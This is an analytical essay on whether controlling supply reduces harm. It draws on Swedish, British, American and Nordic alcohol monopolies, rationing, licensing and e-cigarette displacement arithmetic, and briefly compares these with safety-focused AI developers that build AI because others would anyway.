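# Can controlling supply reduce harm? Alcohol and gambling monopolies, safer-product sellers and safety-focused AI developers

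## What supply control is and how it could reduce harm

Supply control is any rule or arrangement that limits who sells a product, or how much, where, when or in what form they sell it, in order to reduce the harm it does. Governments have applied it to alcohol, gambling, tobacco and cannabis. In Sweden, the state-owned company Systembolaget runs the only shops that may sell most alcoholic drinks to take home, with the aim of limiting drinking. Systembolaget's *Responsibility Report 2025* gives the company's guiding principle as selling alcohol "without driving consumption".

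Some companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) defend their work with a similar argument. They think powerful AI could do great damage, but they expect others to build it anyway and want safety-minded firms to be among the leaders. The shop and the AI company both supply something dangerous on the theory that things would be worse if they didn't. However, Swedish law keeps other shops out of the trade, while an AI company cannot keep out its competitors.

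### Four forms of supply control

A government that worries about a product has options between banning it and leaving it to business. As American states began to legalise cannabis, Caulkins, Kilmer and colleagues (2015) made this the main message of *Options and Issues Regarding Marijuana Legalization*, arguing that several supply options lie between prohibition and the for-profit model of Colorado and Washington State. Supply control short of prohibition takes four forms.

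The Swedish shops are a retail monopoly, a system in which one seller, usually state-owned, has the sole legal right to sell a product to consumers. *Alcohol*, a review of research on alcohol policy (Babor, Casswell and colleagues, 2023), reports that 50 countries have a government monopoly at some level of the alcohol trade, from import to retail. A monopoly is useful for health because it can be run so that nobody in it profits from higher sales. In *Government alcohol monopolies as instruments for public health and welfare*, written for the Finnish prevention association EHYT, the sociologist Robin Room, one of Babor's co-authors, calls this disinterested management, meaning that managers' pay and promotion do not depend on sales volume. He cautions that many older state monopolies existed to raise revenue and pursued it as keenly as any private seller.

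Limits on private licences are far more common. Private firms sell the product, and the state decides how many may do so, where and at what hours. Of the 164 countries that answered a World Health Organization (WHO) survey in 2016, 141 licensed alcohol sellers. Babor and colleagues point out that a tight cap also makes each licence worth more, so the holder has more to lose by serving a child or someone who is drunk.

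Product rules limit what may be sold but not who may sell it, for instance by setting the maximum strength of a drink or the size of its container. The remaining form of supply control, the harm-reduction entrant, is voluntary. This is a seller that joins a harmful market and justifies doing so by offering a less harmful product or practice, such as an e-cigarette maker that tries to win over smokers. Monopolies, licence caps and product rules all depend on the state's power to stop other sellers. An entrant lacks that power, so it can do good only by taking customers from worse sellers and through the way those sellers respond.

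### The routes from supply to harm

The usual explanation for why availability matters is economic. In *Regulating Availability*, Gruenewald (2011) describes a drinker's "full cost" as the price of the alcohol plus the trouble of getting to an open shop, and says that drinkers buy less when this cost rises. The number of outlets, their hours and their prices all affect the full cost.

Babor and colleagues find that large changes in the number of alcohol outlets affect both drinking and harm fairly consistently, while the evidence on small, gradual changes is weaker. Outlets open where demand is high and rents are low, as Gruenewald notes, so a poor district with many bars and many assaults might have had the assaults even with fewer bars.

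Hours of sale are easier to study because they change on a known date. Babor and colleagues report a meta-analysis of six studies, which estimated that one extra day of sale a week raises alcohol consumption per head by 3.4%. In 18 Norwegian cities that extended or cut bars' late-night hours, each additional hour was associated with about 16% more police-recorded assaults. Britain relaxed its closing times after 2003 with little visible effect, but most studies of the change were poor and many pubs barely changed their hours.

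Price can work against the other ways in which supply control reduces drinking. *Effects of Alcohol Retail Privatization on Excessive Alcohol Consumption and Related Harms* (Hahn, Middleton and colleagues, 2012) lists six ways in which privatisation, the replacement of a state monopoly with private sellers, might change drinking. Privatisation brings more outlets, longer hours, a wider range of drinks, more advertising and laxer enforcement of the rules, all of which push consumption up. It also tends to raise average prices, which can push consumption down, but the wider range may include more of the cheap drinks that appeal to heavy drinkers.

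Private sellers also advertise because they compete, whereas a monopoly has no competitors. Babor and colleagues rate a complete ban on alcohol marketing among the best practices, but few such bans exist to evaluate, so they rely on evidence about exposure to advertising and on experience with tobacco. The evidence for age checks is stronger. Raising the American drinking age from 18 to 21 cut night-time traffic deaths among 18- to 20-year-olds by an estimated 17%. It also matters who does the checking, since monopoly shops in Finland and Norway were a third as likely as private shops to sell to young-looking 18-year-olds without asking for identification.

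Limiting the strength of drinks is the least certain way to reduce harm. Weaker drinks reduce alcohol consumption only if people do not make up the difference by drinking more. When American cities restricted sales of single cans and bottles of strong malt liquor, crime fell, but when a large British retail chain withdrew its beers and ciders above 6.5%, researchers found little sign that people drank less.

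Room argues that a state monopoly can also reduce harm through politics, though more slowly, by taking the place of private firms that would have lobbied to loosen the rules.

Buyers and other sellers can defeat these controls through substitution and leakage. Substitution means switching products when one becomes harder or easier to get. If a state makes wine scarce and drinkers turn to spirits, harm may not fall. Leakage is supply that escapes the control, such as border trade, illegal sales and foreign websites. Babor and colleagues estimate that 25–30% of the world's alcohol supply is outside government regulation, as is up to 90% of consumption in some places. A seller's market share is only a rough guide to leakage. Systembolaget sold 72% of the alcohol that Swedes drank in 2024, but the rest includes legal sales of drinks in restaurants and weak beer in grocery shops.

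### Does harm follow the average?

If a rule reduces sales, whether harm also falls depends on who cuts down. The total consumption model is the theory that harm in a population rises and falls with average consumption, because heavy use moves with the average. It goes back to the French demographer Sully Ledermann, who noticed that the regions of France with high average drinking also had high death rates from liver cirrhosis. According to Cook and Skog (1995), in *Alcool, Alcoolisme, Alcoolisation*, Ledermann inferred from this in 1956 that drinkers in any population spread along a curve of the same general shape, with a single peak and a long tail of heavier drinkers. If the shape is fixed, the average determines how many people are in the tail. This was a radical idea, because most scientists of the time thought of alcoholics as a separate group whose drinking had little to do with price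 or opening hours.

Cook and Skog report that, across the populations Skog compared, the share of heavy drinkers, meaning people who drank more than 10 centilitres of pure alcohol a day, grew roughly with the square of average consumption. If one population drinks twice as much on average as another, its share of heavy drinkers is about four times as large. By the same rule, cutting average consumption by 10% would cut the number of heavy drinkers by about 19%, since 0.9 squared is 0.81. If everyone's drinking doubled, everyone who had been drinking more than half the heavy-drinking threshold would now be above it, and there are many more people at half the threshold than at the threshold. However, the square rule comes from comparing populations, and using it to forecast for one country assumes that the country will move along the same curve when its average changes.

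One fair objection, which *Meta-analysis of alcohol price and income elasticities* credits to Duffy, is that the correlation between average consumption and the number of heavy drinkers is partly arithmetic. Heavy drinkers account for so much of the total that a country with many of them must have a high average. In Australia, the top tenth of the population drinks more than half of all the alcohol. Babor and colleagues partly answer this objection with studies that follow a country over time, in which light, medium and heavy drinkers all tend to shift together. A change in the average therefore reflects more than a change among the heaviest drinkers.

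The more serious objection is that heavy users' consumption sometimes doesn't follow the average. *Changes in self-reported alcohol consumption at high and low consumption* (Tran, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of Lithuanian drinkers from 2015 and 2020. Average intake fell by about 7%, while the heaviest tenth drank about a third more. The size of that increase is doubtful. The surveys put average intake at around 11 centilitres of pure alcohol a day, more than twice Babor and colleagues' figure for drinkers in Europe as a whole, and only 38–39% of the people approached took part. The spread within the top tenth also nearly quadrupled, so a few extreme drinkers may account for much of the rise. But the direction matches a finding from Norway, where *Changes in Alcohol Consumption during the COVID-19 Pandemic* found a small change in the total and a larger proportion of heavy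 drinkers.

Lockdown may have harmed people who drank to cope in ways that a supply rule such as shorter shopping hours would not, but not all the exceptions to the total consumption model date from 2020. Rossow and Norström (2012), in *The use of epidemiology in alcohol research*, note that drinking rose substantially in Iceland and Norway from the early 1990s without a matching rise in harm. When Finland cut alcohol taxes in 2004, consumption rose by 10%, and the extra alcohol-related deaths were mostly among poorer groups, with very few among people in work. The total consumption model is therefore a reasonable default for a rule that affects all drinkers, though it is a poor substitute for measuring heavy drinkers directly.

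Lowering average consumption can still do some good even where the heaviest drinkers do not drink less. Rossow and Norström point out that most alcohol-related violence and accidents come from the large majority of drinkers, who are each at modest risk, rather than from the few at high risk. Liver disease is different because it results from long-term heavy drinking.

### The entry test

The total consumption model concerns how much people use. A harm-reduction entrant usually adds to the supply, so the case for it depends on people using its product in place of more harmful ones. A short calculation can show whether this substitution reduces harm overall.

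Say the entrant sells E units, each of which does harm h, in a market where rivals' products do harm H per unit. Call d the displacement rate: the share of the entrant's sales that replaces sales by more harmful rivals and does not add to the total. The entrant then adds E × h of harm and removes d × E × H, so total harm changes by

E × (h − d × H).

Harm falls only if h is less than d × H, which means the displacement rate d must be greater than h/H, the product's harm relative to its rivals'.

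Suppose a new product causes a fifth as much harm per unit as existing ones, so that H is 100 and h is 20, and the entrant sells 1,000 units. Those sales add 20,000 units of harm. If d is 50%, they also remove 50,000 by displacing existing products, so total harm falls by 30,000. If d is 10%, they remove only 10,000, so total harm rises by 10,000 even though the new product is safer. Total harm is unchanged when d is 20%.

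Much of the disagreement over e-cigarettes is about which numbers to use in the formula. *Why public health people are more worried than excited over e-cigarettes* describes harm-reduction advocates as setting the harm of vaping at 1 or 5 on a scale where smoking is 100. At those values, an e-cigarette seller needs a displacement rate of only 1% or 5% to avoid increasing total harm. People who assume moderate harm and expect many non-smokers to take up vaping can use the same formula and conclude that e-cigarette sales increase harm.

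H also has to be the harm of whatever the entrant actually displaces. *A Decision-Theoretic Public Health Framework for Heated Tobacco and Nicotine Vaping Products* points out that devices that heat tobacco without burning it bring less benefit if they draw people away from vaping, which is even less harmful. In the example with d at 50%, the gain would shrink from 30,000 to 6,250 if half of the displaced units came from a product with harm 5.

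The test leaves out the entrant's effects on the rest of the market. Rivals may copy its safer design, or they may cut prices and advertise more. Even a small change per unit can determine whether entry reduces total harm, because rivals usually sell much more than the newcomer. If rivals still sell 10,000 units and competition makes each one 1% less harmful, harm falls by 10,000, which exactly cancels the loss in the example where d was 10%. A safer product may also make the whole habit respectable again, or lead new users to the more harmful version. If rivals sold an extra 300 units as a result, that would cancel the 30,000 gain in the example where d was 50%. Defending entry by its influence on the industry relies on these effects, which are much harder to measure than h or d.

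### How researchers study supply control

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a given policy, so each method needs a substitute for it. The crudest method compares a place before and after the policy and treats everything that changed in between as the policy's effect. Adding a control region helps to separate out other changes. Hahn and colleagues divide sales in the place that changed its policy by sales in the comparison place, both before and after, and take the percentage change in that ratio. If sales rise from 100 to 130 in a state that privatised, and from 100 to 110 in its neighbour, the estimated increase from privatisation is about 18% instead of 30%.

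A good neighbour for comparison is hard to find, so a synthetic control instead uses a weighted mixture of several places that kept their old policy. The weights are chosen so that the mixture closely tracks the place that changed its policy in the years before the change. Randomised trials of shops are rare, but Rossow and Norström describe something close to one, in which the Swedish and Norwegian monopolies introduced self-service in some areas and kept counter service in others. Babor and colleagues put the resulting rise in sales at around 10%. Rossow and Norström recommend weighing several kinds of evidence together, since hidden differences between regions can undermine one design without affecting another.

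Researchers use models when the outcome lies decades ahead or the policy does not exist yet. *Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use* simulated the American population of 2014 and estimated that it would lose about 1.6 million years of life because of vaping. *US Nicotine Vaping Product SimSmoke Simulation Model*, which did not count any harm from vaping itself, found that smoking had fallen faster than tobacco policy could explain, and inferred that vaping had probably played an important part. The accuracy of such models depends on their inputs, and the most basic one is often missing. The first input that Shahab (2024) names in *Modeling the Impact of Vaping* is the actual effect of vaping on diseases such as cancer, as distinct from the likely effect that researchers infer from users' exposure to toxic substances.

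## Early attempts to take the profit out of selling alcohol

Disinterested management, which stops sellers from profiting by selling more alcohol, is much older than the research methods now available for judging it. Swedish towns were running their spirits trade this way by the 1860s, and reformers in Britain and the United States borrowed from them over the next fifty years. The reformers worried that a publican who earns more from each extra glass will try to sell more, whatever the law says about serving drunk customers. Removing that incentive seemed more practical than banning alcohol, although the profits still had to go to someone.

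### The Gothenburg system

The Swedish town of Falun tried the system first, in 1850, but it got its name from Gothenburg, which took it up in 1865. Blomquist and von Koch (1904), in *The Temperance Movement*, a chapter of an English-language handbook on Sweden, explain how it worked. The town entrusted its whole spirits trade to one company. The shareholders got ordinary interest on the money they had invested, and the company gave up the rest of its profit for the benefit of the community. Thulin (1914), in *Temperance Question*, puts the limit on the shareholders' return at 5%. An investor who had put in 1,000 kronor could therefore receive at most 50 kronor a year, and once the company had earned enough to pay that, selling more spirits brought the investor nothing. (OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, later capped its investors' returns too, though at a far higher level.)

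Publicans also had a financial reason to sell food and non-alcoholic drinks rather than spirits. Every public house had to serve food, and the publican earned a commission on food and non-alcoholic drinks but not on spirits.

According to Blomquist and von Koch, companies often left some of their licences unused. Gothenburg's company also went further than the law required. It refused to sell spirits to anyone under 18, although the national age limit was 15, and its pubs stopped serving spirits at six in the evening in winter and seven in summer, although the law allowed them to continue until ten. Some dining rooms allowed a single glass of spirits with a meal. One obvious weakness of the system was that a company could rent out a licence to a private seller, who had the usual reasons to sell as much as possible.

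By 1904, 87 of Sweden's 92 towns had adopted the system. The towns had 216 spirits licences per 100,000 people in 1870 and 80 in 1900. Blomquist and von Koch report that spirits consumption per head fell by about 40% in Stockholm and 45% in Gothenburg over the last twenty years of the nineteenth century. They thought nobody could reasonably dispute the system's benefits.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Licence numbers measure what the companies did, not what drinkers did, and the rate per head falls when a town grows and its licences stay the same. The consumption figures start around 1880, when Gothenburg had already had its company for fifteen years, so they don't compare drinking before and after the system began. *Sweden's drinking habits* (Trolldal, 2025), which covers 162 years of sales records, reports that Sweden's alcohol sales peaked in 1874, and that they rose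 in prosperous years and fell after poor harvests. The companies controlled only spirits, and beer sales were rising until 1900, so some drinkers may have switched to beer. A comparison with other towns would help, but almost every town had joined, partly because the law gave financial privileges to those that did.

Thulin, writing ten years after Blomquist and von Koch, thought the system had improved bars almost everywhere, with decent meals and limits on how much each customer could drink, but had not improved the shops that sold spirits to take home. Stricter bars had sent drinkers to the shops, which led to more drunkenness at home and in the streets. If *The Alcohol Problem*, a book from the 1920s, is right that nine-tenths of Swedish spirits went through the shops, a reform that mainly changed bars missed most of the trade. The shops belonged to the same profit-capped companies, which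 suggests a limit to disinterested management in general, because removing a seller's reason to encourage drinking doesn't give the seller any particular reason to refuse a sale.

### Who got the surplus

At first the companies' surplus paid for benefits to working people that the town had no legal duty to provide, but it soon went into the town's general funds. Blomquist and von Koch regretted the change, though they didn't think it made much difference. Money for extra services relieves a town's budget in the end, since nobody can say exactly which services the town would otherwise have paid for itself.

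Thulin took the problem more seriously. He reports that some towns opposed, or at least disliked, measures that would have cut drinking appreciably, because they shared directly in the profits. From 1895 town councils also decided whether to allow the spirits trade at all, even though it supported their budgets. The law later divided the surplus among towns, county councils, agricultural societies and rural communes, and set aside 1% of it to promote temperance. This reduced each town's stake in the trade but gave many more public bodies a share. By the end of 1911 a government committee had reported on how to end all these bodies' dependence on alcohol money.

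The critics' charge is therefore credible, although no one measured how much stricter the towns would have been without the money. Under the cap, higher sales benefited the town treasury instead of the shareholders. Thulin, like Blomquist and von Koch before him, concluded that the system worked properly only where the public watched it and officials felt responsible for it. Both accounts mention abuses, especially in smaller communities.

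### Ration books

The next reform dealt with the shops. From October 1912 Gothenburg's company sold bottled spirits only to holders of a personal certificate, which it refused to anyone convicted of drunkenness, anyone who had committed a crime while drunk and anyone who lived on poor relief because of drink. It recorded each purchase on the certificate and could withdraw it from a buyer who exceeded the maximum. The physician Ivan Bratt set up a similar scheme in Stockholm, and the national system that followed is usually known by his name.

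Under the Bratt system, a customer applied for a ration book, the *motbok*, giving name, age and occupation. The company checked with the authorities and then set a personal limit. *The Alcohol Problem* reports that the maximum was four litres of spirits a month, that only a third of book holders were entitled to that much, and that there were more than a million books. Buyers also needed the book for wine. Beer was not rationed, but the law limited it to 3.2% alcohol by weight. Bratt's reforms also limited the profits of private restaurant keepers, so they too had little to gain from selling more spirits.

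Unlike the profit cap, rationing reduces harm by acting directly on the heaviest drinkers. If the spirits were 40% alcohol, four litres a month comes to about 5 centilitres of pure alcohol a day, half the amount that Skog counted as heavy drinking. Drinkers could still add beer, restaurant drinks or a relative's ration, but they could no longer buy unlimited spirits from a shop. The limits were also openly unequal, with officials setting rations by social class and sex, according to *Righteousness or the right to drink?*, a study of the 1950s debate over the system.

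Paul Nystedt, Lars-Fredrik Andersson and Liselott Eriksson tested how purchase limits affected sales by comparing cities that introduced them with cities that did not. They could do this because the companies adopted rationing at different times during the 1910s. Jönköping University's *Alcohol regulations reduced sales* reports that sales fell by around 20% on average in the cities that introduced limits. Nearly every town already had a profit-capped company, so the 20% is an estimate of what the limits achieved on top of disinterested management and provides little evidence about the effect of the cap itself.

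The three researchers also looked for leakage, the standard objection to such rules. Sales did not rise in neighbouring cities or in restaurants, and convictions for moonshining and similar offences did not increase. The sales results are fairly reassuring, but the conviction figures are less so because they depend on how hard the police look and leave out stills that nobody found. A new law had also helped to close one route for leakage. From 1914 a company that adopted individual control could ask the government for a protected area into which outside dealers could not bring spirits.

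However, the companies chose whether to ration. Cities that did may already have been turning against drink, so their sales might have fallen somewhat anyway. Rationing also failed to reduce poverty, at least in the short run. This surprised Nystedt, because the authorities had wanted to make spirits harder to buy for people who were poor or at risk of poverty. He notes that the study covers too few years to rule out a slower effect.

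Sweden rationed alcohol nationally from 1919 to 1955. According to Trolldal's figures, sales in those years were around 4 litres of pure alcohol per person aged 15 and over, compared with nearly 9 litres in the 1860s and 1870s, though higher beer taxes and the spread of local monopolies had begun to reduce sales before rationing started. The end of rationing is a better test of its effect. Consumption rose sharply and the number of drunkenness offences doubled, while Finland, which kept a revised version of its own, milder purchase controls at about the same time, saw little change. Sweden had also lifted its restrictions on medium-strength beer, so rationing may not fully explain the earlier restraint. The state then raised prices and sales fell back a little, which suggests that higher prices could partly replace rationing.

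Rationing lasted for more than a generation. Jönköping University's *Sweden's alcohol policy* (2025) describes the period as relatively stable, but with political opposition and dissatisfied consumers throughout. When rationing ended, Sweden kept the shops. Systembolaget, founded in 1955, has run them ever since.

### State pubs in Carlisle

Britain's version of disinterested management began as a war measure. In 1915 the government started building an enormous explosives factory at Gretna, on the Scottish border, and thousands of well-paid builders and munitions workers took the train to nearby Carlisle to drink. Drunkenness convictions in the city rose from about 250 a year before the war to 950 in 1916, according to Reiss's *The State as Licensed Victualler* (1936). In June 1916 the Central Control Board, the body in charge of wartime drinking rules, took over five breweries and 363 licensed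 premises across 300 square miles, according to The National Archives' *The Carlisle Experiment*.

The state now owned the pubs, and their managers became government employees on fixed salaries, with commission only on food and soft drinks. A trade union and Labour Party committee that visited in 1920 admitted in its report that some managers were earning less than when their pay had depended on liquor sales (Talbot, 2004, *The Case for the State Control of the UK Brewing Industry*). The board also closed nearly 40% of the pubs by 1917, took away grocers' licences, banned alcohol advertising, brewed weaker beer and stopped the sale of spirits on Saturdays. It forbade "chasers", the glasses of spirits that people drank alongside their beer. The remaining pubs got larger rooms that were easier to supervise, and some got bowling greens.

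A minister told Parliament that convictions fell from 380 in the fourteen weeks before state control to 183 in the first fourteen weeks under it (Hansard, 1916). But convictions were falling all over the country, because the government had cut pub hours and raised alcohol taxes everywhere. Figures from Hansard (1920), Parliament's official record, allow a comparison with the county boroughs, the larger towns of England and Wales that ran their own local government.

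| Year | Convictions for drunkenness per 10,000 people, Carlisle | All county boroughs, including London |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 52 | 73 |
| 1915 | 52 | 55 |
| 1916 | 180 | 33 |
| 1917 | 61 | 19 |
| 1918 | 15 | 12 |
| 1919 | 13 | 24 |

Between 1914 and 1918 Carlisle's rate fell by 71%, less than the 83% fall in the county boroughs. In 1919, when wartime conditions ended, the rate in the county boroughs nearly doubled while Carlisle's stayed low. Between 1914 and 1919, Carlisle's rate therefore fell by 75%, compared with 68% in the county boroughs. The 1916 spike is also somewhat exaggerated, because officials calculated the rate using the 1914 population, which left out the newcomers. Sir J. D. Rees, a critic of the scheme, told Parliament in 1920 that Carlisle had always been a sober town, and the 1914 figures support his claim.

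*Civil Servants Pouring Pints*, by McKee, an economist at Queen's University Belfast, uses a longer series and a better comparison. McKee collected conviction figures by hand for 54 county boroughs from 1905 to 1937 and built a synthetic Carlisle from a mixture of other towns. McKee chose the mixture to match Carlisle on conviction rates before 1916, the number of pubs, the number of young men, occupations, overcrowding and the number of police officers. Compared with this mixture, male convictions for simple drunkenness in Carlisle were 48% lower under state management, and convictions for being drunk while committing a minor crime were 63% lower.

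The factory gave the government a reason for the takeover that had little to do with Carlisle's long-run drinking habits, which makes the scheme easier to learn from than if the government had picked its drunkest or most temperate city. But the factory also caused the spike in convictions, and when it closed after the war and the workers left, convictions would have dropped with or without state pubs. Any estimate that starts from the 1916 peak therefore credits the scheme with the drop caused by their departure. The closure is a much weaker explanation for why convictions stayed low in the years that followed. Reiss puts the average at 64 a year for the ten years before 1936.

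Policing is harder to account for. Convictions depend on constables' decisions to make arrests as well as on how many people are drunk, and police forces differed in what they treated as drunkenness. McKee matched towns on the number of officers, which doesn't measure how strict they were. Carlisle's chief constable repeatedly praised the scheme in his annual reports, and his own force produced the conviction figures that made it look good. This doesn't prove that his officers were lenient, but with only a few hundred arrests a year, a change in their attitude could have noticeably altered the figures.

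The size of the estimates is also uncertain because McKee's poster, which comes from doctoral research still in progress, does not report the usual check on a synthetic control. That check repeats the calculation for each of the other towns, as if it too had nationalised its pubs, to see how often a gap as large appears by chance.

A committee under Lord Southborough examined the scheme in 1927 and was unconvinced that closing half the pubs had made drinking fall more than it had elsewhere, The Spectator reported. This does not necessarily contradict McKee, because people who drink the same amount over dinner in a well-lit room may be less likely to be brought before a magistrate. The Royal Commission on Licensing, which sat from 1929 to 1931, was more favourable. A majority of its members wanted to try public ownership in other areas, according to The Spectator (1937), but no government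 did so.

Even if the whole effect is real, nobody can say how much of it came from taking away the managers' commission, because Carlisle also got fewer pubs, weaker beer, no advertising and a ban on selling spirits on Saturdays in the same few years. A private brewer under strict enough rules might have achieved part of this result. The best argument for public ownership is that it made these changes easy, since the board could close a pub without fighting its owner.

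The scheme still made money, and opponents attacked it for that too. Its profits came to just over £1 million by March 1929, according to Hansard (1930), and the state had recovered its capital by 1927. Reiss attributes the profits mainly to lower costs, because the managers had closed redundant pubs and concentrated brewing in one brewery instead of five. The Treasury therefore had a financial interest in Carlisle's drinking, just as Swedish towns had in theirs. But the profits averaged less than £80,000 a year, a trivial sum to a national government, whereas a Swedish town could come to rely on its surplus. Carlisle's managers were also salaried civil servants who worked far from the Treasury and had nothing to gain from sending it more money. However, The Spectator (1957) reported a fraud investigation into the state pubs' finances. Parliament abolished the scheme in 1971.

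### The South Carolina Dispensary

South Carolina borrowed the idea of a state monopoly from the European reformers but kept the revenue motive. In 1892 the state was close to adopting prohibition when its governor, Benjamin Tillman, persuaded the legislature to take over the liquor trade instead. According to the historian Richard Hamm's *Dispensary* entry in the South Carolina Encyclopedia, the law banned private sales and let each county choose between a government liquor shop, called a dispensary, and local prohibition. All but two counties eventually chose the dispensary. A state board appointed county boards, which appointed dispensers to sell liquor at set prices. The state, the county and the municipality shared the profits.

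Tillman presented the plan as a way to encourage temperance and clean up politics, but it did badly at both. People resisted the special constables who enforced the law, and enforcement led to a riot in the town of Darlington. The state militia then revolted, and Tillman imposed martial law. Within a few years, in Hamm's account, the system had lost its temperance purpose and become "a money-making machine", with fights over jobs and widespread corruption. The legislature closed the state system in 1907.

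The revenue motive probably wasn't the only cause, since Swedish towns also relied partly on liquor money without problems on this scale. In Sweden a separate company ran the trade, its shareholders had a fixed return, and the publican earned nothing on spirits. South Carolina gave politicians control of the buying, the appointments and the profits, and the arrangement gave none of them a reason to want lower sales. The state had also imposed its monopoly on a population that partly rejected it, so officials had to enforce an unpopular law while profiting from it.

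The corruption does not show whether South Carolinians drank less. In *Dispensing Taste*, a study of Charleston in these years, Powell argues that the system failed to confront the drinking habits its supporters objected to. The profits were harder to give up than the state board. After 1907 the law let counties keep their own dispensaries, and six did. They did so much business that six more counties had joined them by 1913. Voters ended the remaining dispensaries in 1915 by choosing prohibition for the whole state. But after national prohibition ended in 1933, many American states set up liquor monopolies.

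## The Nordic alcohol monopolies

Sweden's Systembolaget is a modern form of disinterested management, and Finland, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands have similar state monopolies. These monopolies provide much better evidence than the nineteenth-century companies did, because since the 1960s Sweden and Finland have several times loosened the rules for only one drink, region or day of the week. Researchers can therefore compare drinking under the old and new rules.

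### How the shops work

Systembolaget's monopoly covers drinks above 3.5% alcohol, and grocers may sell weaker beer. *Estimating the public health impact of disbanding a government alcohol monopoly* (Stockwell, Sherk and colleagues, 2018) describes a company that has an explicit mandate to reduce alcohol-related harm, reports to the health ministry and has no profit motive. Systembolaget adds 19% and a fixed charge to the price it paid the supplier, before alcohol tax, and every shop charges the same. A wine that costs the company 50 kronor before tax brings in 9.50 kronor plus the fixed charge, whoever made it. The shops run no special offers and do not advertise to increase sales.

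According to WHO's *Nordic alcohol monopolies* (2025), EU law permits the monopolies as long as they do not discriminate against imported goods. Sweden and Finland gave up their monopolies on importing and wholesaling alcohol when they joined the EU in 1995, and kept only the shops.

In 2018 Systembolaget had 436 shops, plus about 500 agents in rural areas who took orders. Most shops were open for nine hours on weekdays and five on Saturdays, and closed on Sundays. Customers must be at least 20, although bars may serve people from 18. Systembolaget tells cashiers to ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. *Impulsive Consumption and Financial Wellbeing* (Ben-David and Bos, 2017) reports that cashiers do this 95–96% of the time when the company sends in young-looking test customers.

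Finland's Alko has a similar monopoly, but Finnish grocers can sell stronger drinks than Swedish grocers can. In Norway, only Vinmonopolet may sell wine, spirits and stronger beer to take home, and it also operates without a profit motive.

WHO points out that people in the monopoly countries drink less than the EU average. Iceland, Norway and Sweden have some of Europe's lowest rates of alcohol-related death, while Finland, whose monopoly covers much less of the market, is closer to the average. Supporters of monopolies would expect this pattern, but the same countries also have high alcohol taxes, marketing restrictions and a long history of temperance campaigns. Cases in which a government changed how shops sold alcohol and little else are more informative.

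### Beer in the grocery shops

Swedish policymakers in the 1960s wanted people to switch from spirits to weaker drinks. From 1965 grocers could sell medium beer, of up to about 4.5% alcohol, and two years later its sales were still growing by about 25% a year. From November 1967 the government's Alcohol Policy Commission tried letting grocers in two counties, Värmland and the county around Gothenburg, sell strong beer of up to 5.6%. Until then, customers had to buy strong beer from Systembolaget.

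Nilsson (2008), in *Does a pint a day affect your child's pay?*, reports that the trial abruptly raised the number of shops allowed to sell strong beer around Gothenburg from 26 Systembolaget shops to about 1,500. Customers had to be 21 at Systembolaget but only 16 at the grocer's, and grocers barely enforced that limit. In the first half of 1968, people in the Gothenburg county bought 15.3 litres of strong beer each, up from 1.8 litres a year earlier. The commission had planned to continue the trial until the end of 1968, but stopped it in July, after eight and a half months, because of reports of heavy drinking among young people.

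Total drinking rose much less than these figures suggest, because strong beer largely replaced other drinks. People in the two counties bought an extra 11.8 million litres of strong beer in six months. Over the same period, medium beer sales across Sweden were about 10 million litres below their previous growth trend. If both beers were at their maximum strength, the extra strong beer contained 660,000 litres of pure alcohol and the missing medium beer 450,000. Spirits sales also fell, by 10% in one county and 5% in the other, compared with 4% in the rest of the country. The commission estimated that total alcohol consumption in the two counties rose by 5% at most, although it had to infer the loss of medium beer from a national trend.

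An average rise of 5% could include a much larger rise among teenagers, whose access had changed most. Linnros and Nilsson (2025) report in *Prenatal Conditions and Midlife Mental Health* that arrests for drunkenness in the trial counties rose by 15% among people under 21 and did not change among older people.

Nilsson used this difference between the age groups to study babies whose mothers were pregnant during the trial. He compared the adult lives of first-born children of mothers under 21 in the two counties with those of similar children born shortly before or afterwards. He then subtracted the corresponding difference in the rest of Sweden, and the difference for children of older mothers, who could already buy strong beer at Systembolaget. Another event could affect the result only if it harmed the children of young mothers in those two counties at that time. He concentrated on children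 conceived before the trial began, because easier access to beer might have changed who became pregnant.

Around the age of 30, the exposed children of young mothers had less schooling, lower earnings and more dependence on welfare than expected from the comparison groups. The published study, *Alcohol Availability, Prenatal Conditions, and Long-Term Economic Outcomes* (Nilsson, 2017), found that the effects on earnings were largest in the lower half of the distribution and that boys suffered more than girls. Linnros and Nilsson then followed the children into middle age. Those exposed in the womb were 16% more likely to receive treatment for a mental health condition between the ages of 42 and 47, and their total earnings from 26 to 47 were 16% lower. Children in neighbouring counties and those born just before the trial started showed no such effect.

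These are very large effects for a short trial that barely changed average drinking. They are possible, since young Swedes tended to drink heavily at weekends and doctors did not yet warn pregnant women about alcohol. But nobody recorded what the mothers drank, so the studies can estimate the effect of having beer on sale nearby but not how much drinking caused it. The sample is also small, because young mothers in the two counties had only a few hundred first babies each quarter. The tests on neighbouring counties and adjacent birth dates make chance or a local economic shock less likely. The evidence that the trial did lasting damage is stronger than the evidence for how much damage it did.

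The teenagers who gained access to the beer seem to have fared better. Thern, Jia and colleagues (2017) followed them for four decades and found no increase in alcohol-related illness or death (*No effects of increased alcohol availability during adolescence on alcohol-related morbidity*). An evaluation of only the customers' health would have missed the harm that Nilsson found.

Finland made a bigger change at the start of 1969, when it let grocers throughout the country sell beer of up to 4.7%. Total alcohol consumption rose by nearly 50% in a year, according to WHO's *Availability of alcohol*. *Whose Drinking Does the Liberalization of Alcohol Policy Increase?* (Mäkelä, 2002) describes grocery sales as only the greatest of the changes in a new alcohol law, so beer may not account for the whole increase. The rise was still much larger than the 5% in Sweden, and what grocers already sold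 probably explains much of the difference. Swedish grocers already sold medium beer, so many customers moved up one strength. Finnish customers could now buy medium beer with their groceries for the first time, and it added to what they already drank.

Sweden ended grocery sales of medium beer in 1977. The WHO concludes that moving beer into private shops significantly raised overall consumption in both countries, particularly among young people.

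### Opening on Saturdays

Systembolaget closed its shops on Saturdays from 1981. As customers increasingly asked for longer hours, parliament agreed to a trial, and in February 2000 the shops in six of Sweden's 21 counties began opening on Saturdays. The social researchers Thor Norström and Ole-Jörgen Skog designed the trial. They chose counties that differed in size, location and urbanisation, and excluded a band of buffer counties from the comparison so that people crossing county lines to shop would not distort the results.

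Sales rose by about 4%. Norström and Skog found no significant increase in assaults or health problems, but warned that their crime figures were imprecise. Parliament saw these results as favorable and extended Saturday opening to the whole country in July 2001.

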